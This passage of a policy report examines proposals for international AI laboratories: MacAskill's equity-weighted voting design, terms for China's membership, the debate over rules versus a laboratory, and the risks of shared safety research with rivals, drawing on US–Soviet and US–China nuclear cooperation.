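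MacAskill thinks the United States might accept because it would share the costs, attract foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. Its allies would also have some leverage. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that chipmakers need. He considers such threats unlikely today, but more plausible if governments believe that AGI is close and that a country left outside could lose all influence.

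### Who would control an "Intelsat for AGI"?

Countries' votes in MacAskill's project would depend on their share of the equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. He reserves 10 percent for countries in good standing, meaning those that respect the training limit and do not attack members. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but companies would get no votes.

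Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 percent of the vote, could carry them alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model and whom to exclude, need two-thirds. The United States and the eight smaller founders together would have 67 percent, just enough to pass them. If the smaller founders held equal shares of just under 2 percent each, losing any one of them would leave the group short.

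The United States could replace a reluctant ally's votes with votes from outside the founding group, so each ally has less power than it first seems. The United States needs fewer than 15 points beyond its own, and countries outside that group could hold up to 33. MacAskill's summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), so outside votes alone would not be enough, but his draft treaty omits this rule.

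The draft also leaves unclear whether non-voting equity counts towards the total. If it does not, the American share of the vote rises as companies buy in. Once 22 percent of the equity carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78 points, exactly two-thirds, enough to take major decisions alone.

If each state had one vote, as on CERN's council, any five of the other eight founders could pass an ordinary decision against the wishes of the United States. MacAskill concedes that his arrangement underrepresents most of humanity, but he assumes that the project needs the United States and that the country would not accept less influence. He also relies on physical checks. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold only part of the encrypted model weights.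 These checks might protect the allies better than their 15 percent, although he doubts that the United States would accept the shutdown switches.

### Could China join?

| Design | What it would build | Members | Terms for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIRNE (Hoos and Irgens) | A public centre for large-scale AI research | EU states and like-minded countries | No invitation |
| Centre for Future Generations | Trustworthy general-purpose models | EU and European Economic Area, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Not among the founders; later members would face limits on sensitive technology |
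| EFAI | New kinds of AI, and start-ups based on them | Seven EU states at first | No invitation; the aim is European sovereignty |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Advanced AI that is safe by design | Any state that signs the treaty | Could help to lead it, if it banned large training runs at home |
| Brundage's coalition | Advanced civilian AI | A growing group of companies and states | Could join as the coalition grows |
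| Oxford's blueprint | Frontier models | Mid-sized states | Outside the group it is meant for |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | AGI | Nine founders and later investors | Could buy a minority share, if it accepted limits on its own training |

MAGIC and MacAskill's project most clearly define how China could join. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China championing the MAGIC treaty together. MacAskill would invite China only after the founders had set the rules. If China accepted them, it could buy advanced chips and receive a share of the profits. If it refused and trained large models anyway, members would end all AI-related trade with it.

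Even if China bought the entire 23 percent on offer, it could not block a major decision that the founders agreed on. The data centres would be in the founders' territory, and only founders would hold parts of the model weights. The Soviet deputy minister Boris Vannikov had a similar worry about access to CERN, and the Soviet Union helped found its own laboratory instead. China already has capable AI companies, so it would have a stronger reason to stay out than the Soviet Union did.

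### Rules before a laboratory

Some people who expect catastrophic risks from AI within a few years think a CERN for AI would distract governments from regulating the technology. In their view, the version governments might fund is a new laboratory that would trail the leading companies and so have little effect on them. They think a version that merged the leading companies' projects and paused all other frontier development could make AI safer, but that companies and governments are unlikely to accept it. These critics would prefer a treaty setting "red lines" that no developer may cross, followed by an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA.

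EFAI's size supports the first part of this objection, and the absence of any government behind a plan like MAGIC supports the second. The proposal to set rules first and build an institution later has some precedent. The EU passed its AI Act before officials had worked out many of the technical thresholds, and governments agreed on a general convention to protect the ozone layer before they negotiated binding limits. But in the nuclear case, the institution came first. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, and gave it much of its present inspection work after the treaty.

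Advocates of a laboratory reply that rules cannot make companies use safety methods that nobody has invented. Reddel and Pataki argue that the leading companies invest far more in making AI capable than in making it safe, so a public institute focused on trustworthy AI could overtake them in that area. The Centre for Future Generations adds that OpenAI has admitted that current safety techniques "won't scale" to much more powerful systems. MacAskill, by contrast, has become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI do what people intend.

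The two sides are partly addressing different problems. A government can limit the size of training runs without any new safety science, and a laboratory's discoveries will not help much if companies find them too costly to use. But red lines on a model's behaviour need reliable tests, which somebody has to develop. A laboratory that trails the companies could do some of that work, for example by studying how smaller models reason. It would need access to the companies' most advanced models to test for dangerous abilities that only those models have.

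## Would a shared safety laboratory build trust or spread capabilities?

Safety research may be the easiest part of AI for rivals to share, but a laboratory that studies dangerous models needs access to them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearest design for such a laboratory, the AI Safety Project. The project would own a large amount of compute, recruit leading researchers and engineers, and negotiate access to the main companies' models. Its staff would work on making AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. The design follows CERN and ITER, but Ho and colleagues want companies and civil society to take part as well as governments.

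The project was not designed for diplomacy. A table in the proposal, which matches the functions of international bodies to their aims, marks safety research as doing nothing to manage geopolitical risk. It lists monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips as the ways to do that. Under the proposal, the American and British governments, leading companies and civil society groups would start the project, and membership would ideally widen later. If China joined, it and the other members would each have to consider what capabilities the other side might gain from the work.

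### How it could build trust

A joint laboratory would give scientists from rival countries regular working contact. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that governments may need such contacts in an emergency, because cooperation between experts often depends on earlier dealings between them.

The laboratory could also develop common tests. Countries that test models in the same way can interpret and build on each other's results, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* According to Chatham House, a CERN for AI safety could also compare models from several companies, which no single company can do. Shared evidence about risks would help too, but governments can get some of that without a laboratory. For example, thirty countries, including the United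 States and China, contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety, which was released in interim form in May 2024.

Tools for verification (checking that another country keeps an agreement) would probably improve relations between governments the most, because they are useful even when the two sides distrust each other. The best precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In the experiment, each country let the other's scientists measure a blast at its test site with their own instruments. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements, and the 1974 treaty came into force in 1990 with new rules on verification. The experiment addressed a narrow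 question that both governments already wanted answered.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks a country takes when it does safety research with a rival.

One concern is that safety research could make AI more capable everywhere. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. This made models safer, but it also made them perform better. A government might object even if both countries gained equally, because it wanted the improvement for itself or thought that nobody should have it.

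A rival might also gain more than its partner. The worst case is that someone copies a model's weights, but a visiting researcher could learn a good deal from its design or training process. Microsoft's research laboratory in China, founded in 1998, shows how skills spread through ordinary work. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a way of building neural networks with many more layers, which advanced the whole field. The laboratory therefore helped the industry both in China and elsewhere, and it is hard to calculate which gained more.

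The third risk is exposing secrets outside AI. Researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to it. Testing whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons also draws on expertise that governments guard closely.

Finally, a partner could sabotage jointly written software by hiding a backdoor in it, or could use the shared computers for harmful work. Vetting staff would help prevent this, but it would not stop the spread of safety methods that also improve capabilities, which can happen even if everyone in the laboratory is honest.

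### Which research could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
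| Evaluations of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They favour verification and protocols but don't rule out the other two areas. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. They also leave out the benefits of cooperation, so a riskier area could still be worth more.

Verification suits a shared laboratory because it checks a claim that somebody has already made. If two countries agreed to limit the compute used in any training run, their scientists could jointly develop a way to prove how much a run had used without teaching either side how to train a better model. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, similarly allowed only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance.

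Inspectors might still learn how a data centre's owners protect it, and a country that helped write the checking software could hide a flaw that would let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws. The methods are also immature, and any hardware that measures compute would have to withstand tampering by the country that owns it.

Shared infrastructure looks less suitable. A computing cluster that can run large safety experiments can also train harmful systems, and connecting it to national facilities may reveal how those facilities work. Bucknall and colleagues see an advantage in sharing a cluster, because each partner would have a better chance of noticing what the others were doing. The partners could also use it to test methods of verifying computation.

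These ratings pose a problem for a CERN for AI. A shared research cluster is the part of the plan most like CERN, as Bucknall and colleagues note themselves, but it belongs to the area with the highest risks. Writing protocols hardly requires a laboratory, and a modest one would probably be enough for much verification research. RAND is even more cautious, and suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss risk management and incident reporting, which diplomats and experts can do without a laboratory.

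### What happened when nuclear rivals shared safety technology

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, explain that both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation. The early devices were also simple enough for the Americans to describe without revealing sensitive information about their weapons. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the system they protect. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is part of how a company builds the model.

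China did not get the same help. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Chinese weapons scientists asked for it in the early 1980s, when Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited their test site. American officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

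Hecker ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped set up a programme of exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories, which Washington approved in 1994. He wanted to begin with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust, but officials worried about espionage limited the work to subjects such as export controls and the protection of nuclear materials. Even within those limits, the two sides demonstrated a complete system for securing nuclear materials at an institute in Beijing in June 1998. Chinese scientists who had earlier spent long periods at American laboratories later built their country's system of nuclear safeguards.

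Personal contact gave each side only a partial view of the other. In October 1994 Hecker visited the weapons scientists in Mianyang and found them candid. He did not know that their organisation was conducting a nuclear test that week, which a later history describes as a substantial step towards more advanced warheads. The Americans had their own motives too, and three of five visitors who toured Chinese weapons sites in 1990 had links to American intelligence analysis.

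The exchanges ended in 1999, after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing warhead designs. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up its programme. The panel thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American warheads. It advised the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts before abandoning them. According to Hecker, nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

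In 2004 China's weapons scientists wanted to resume exchanges with American weapons laboratories. The general in charge asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials were willing to call it legal but could not agree on calling it beneficial. The weapons laboratory exchanges never restarted, although work with China's civilian institutes did.

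Hecker is defending a programme he helped to create, so he may overstate its benefits. But his account also shows that suspicion was enough to end it, though nobody had traced the stolen designs to the exchanges. A joint AI laboratory could face similar accusations whenever a Chinese company released a model that resembled an American one, even if nothing had leaked.

### Safeguards and their costs

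The simplest safeguard that Ho and colleagues propose is to restrict membership, which would keep models away from countries that might misuse them. If China were excluded, however, the laboratory could do little to improve relations with it. Ho and colleagues also want broad membership in the long run so that developers around the world take notice of the research, and the restriction would delay that.

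Another safeguard is structured access, which lets researchers study a model under set limits without handing over its weights. They might send it questions through an online interface and record the answers. Ho and colleagues think this is enough for developing tests and for red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Chatham House is less confident, because designing good tests may require the ability to copy a model, and a copy could spread before anyone had tested it properly. Even an online interface can leak some of a model's capabilities, since a rival can train its own model to imitate the answers.

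The laboratory would also depend on the companies' goodwill. Leading companies have volunteered to open their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubts that these promises will mean much unless the law requires access. After publishing a company's failures, the laboratory would have to ask that company for access to its next model.

Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, needs access to the model's weights. Ho and colleagues suggest using older models, since the latest ones are the most sensitive. They also observe that models that were at the frontier a year ago are already outdated and widely available. That makes them safer to share but weakens the case for a special laboratory, because scientists can study a widely available model almost anywhere. Findings from older models may also not apply to newer ones.

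The strictest proposals use high-security biology laboratories as a model. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, takes Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as a precedent for governing a joint AI facility. It considers how to protect the facility's research secrets and how the facility should respond if advanced AI threatened global security. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Level 4 laboratory at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where researchers work in independent groups. This separation limits what any one spy can learn. The comparison with biology is imperfect, because a pathogen has to physically leave the building, while model weights can be sent over a network and a researcher can remember a training method.

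Separation also harms the research, because scientists cannot easily correct work they cannot see. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising and suppressing safety research could slow it down. They suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, but this would be harder to secure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that strict security would slow research and make it much harder to recruit and keep staff, even in a project limited to the United States and its allies. A laboratory that included rivals would need even stricter rules. Scientists who are not allowed to discuss their work are also unlikely to form the working relationships that make a joint laboratory attractive to diplomats.

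### Drawing researchers away from the companies

A successful laboratory might weaken safety work elsewhere. Ho and colleagues worry that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced models, where they can see how developers train a system and can raise objections before its release. Chatham House shares this concern, but also worries that good researchers may not want to join a public body that lags behind the companies.

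Ho and colleagues suggest giving company researchers dual appointments or advisory roles at the laboratory. This would keep some of them close to new models and bring practical knowledge into the project. But a researcher who split the week between a company and scientists from a rival country would be a security concern, and companies would probably limit what such people could discuss. Dual appointments could also increase the companies' influence over a body meant to be independent of them. The project might still enlarge the field if, as Ho and colleagues hope, its prestige and equipment attracted people who would not otherwise work on safety.

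### Building only the helpful capabilities

In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill argues that an international project should limit the spread of dangerous capabilities another way, by restricting the most dangerous kinds of AI while promoting kinds that help people manage the risks. He worries most about AI that can do AI research, because it could improve itself faster than governments could respond. Under his proposal, only the international project could train very large models meant for AI research or for other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train other large models, possibly with inspectors on their staff and regular tests during training.

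Helpful kinds of AI include tools for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation. Developing these tools together could suit rivals, because a country can benefit when its adversary has some of them. For example, the United States and China might both gain if each had AI that was good at finding treaties acceptable to both sides.

MacAskill acknowledges that other people might adapt a permitted model for prohibited uses, for example by training it further. This is a serious difficulty because today's leading models are general-purpose. A model that analyses policy well must be able to reason through long, complicated problems, and that ability is also useful for AI research. His proposal would work better if developers could build systems that excel at forecasting or negotiation and little else, just as chess programs excel only at chess. He accepts that the proposal might slightly increase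 the risk from dangerous capabilities, but thinks the benefits could justify it.

### Contacts between the United States and China

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. This is far more ambitious than a safety project or the recent contacts between the two countries' researchers, which have mostly been meetings and jointly written papers. At the April 2026 London meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together Western and Chinese scientists, participants urged states to recognise AI-assisted biological misuse as a common threat and to coordinate the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA (*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*, 2026). An earlier meeting in Venice had identified verification as an area for cooperation.

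Scientists already work together without a shared institution. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers and has stayed there since, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-authors. A new laboratory would therefore have to offer something these scientists cannot get by writing papers together, such as access to company models, but that access would also make the laboratory risky.

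The two countries do have a joint facility for nuclear security, a training and research centre outside Beijing that opened in 2016. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, says that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations held a meeting of experts at the centre to continue the discussion.
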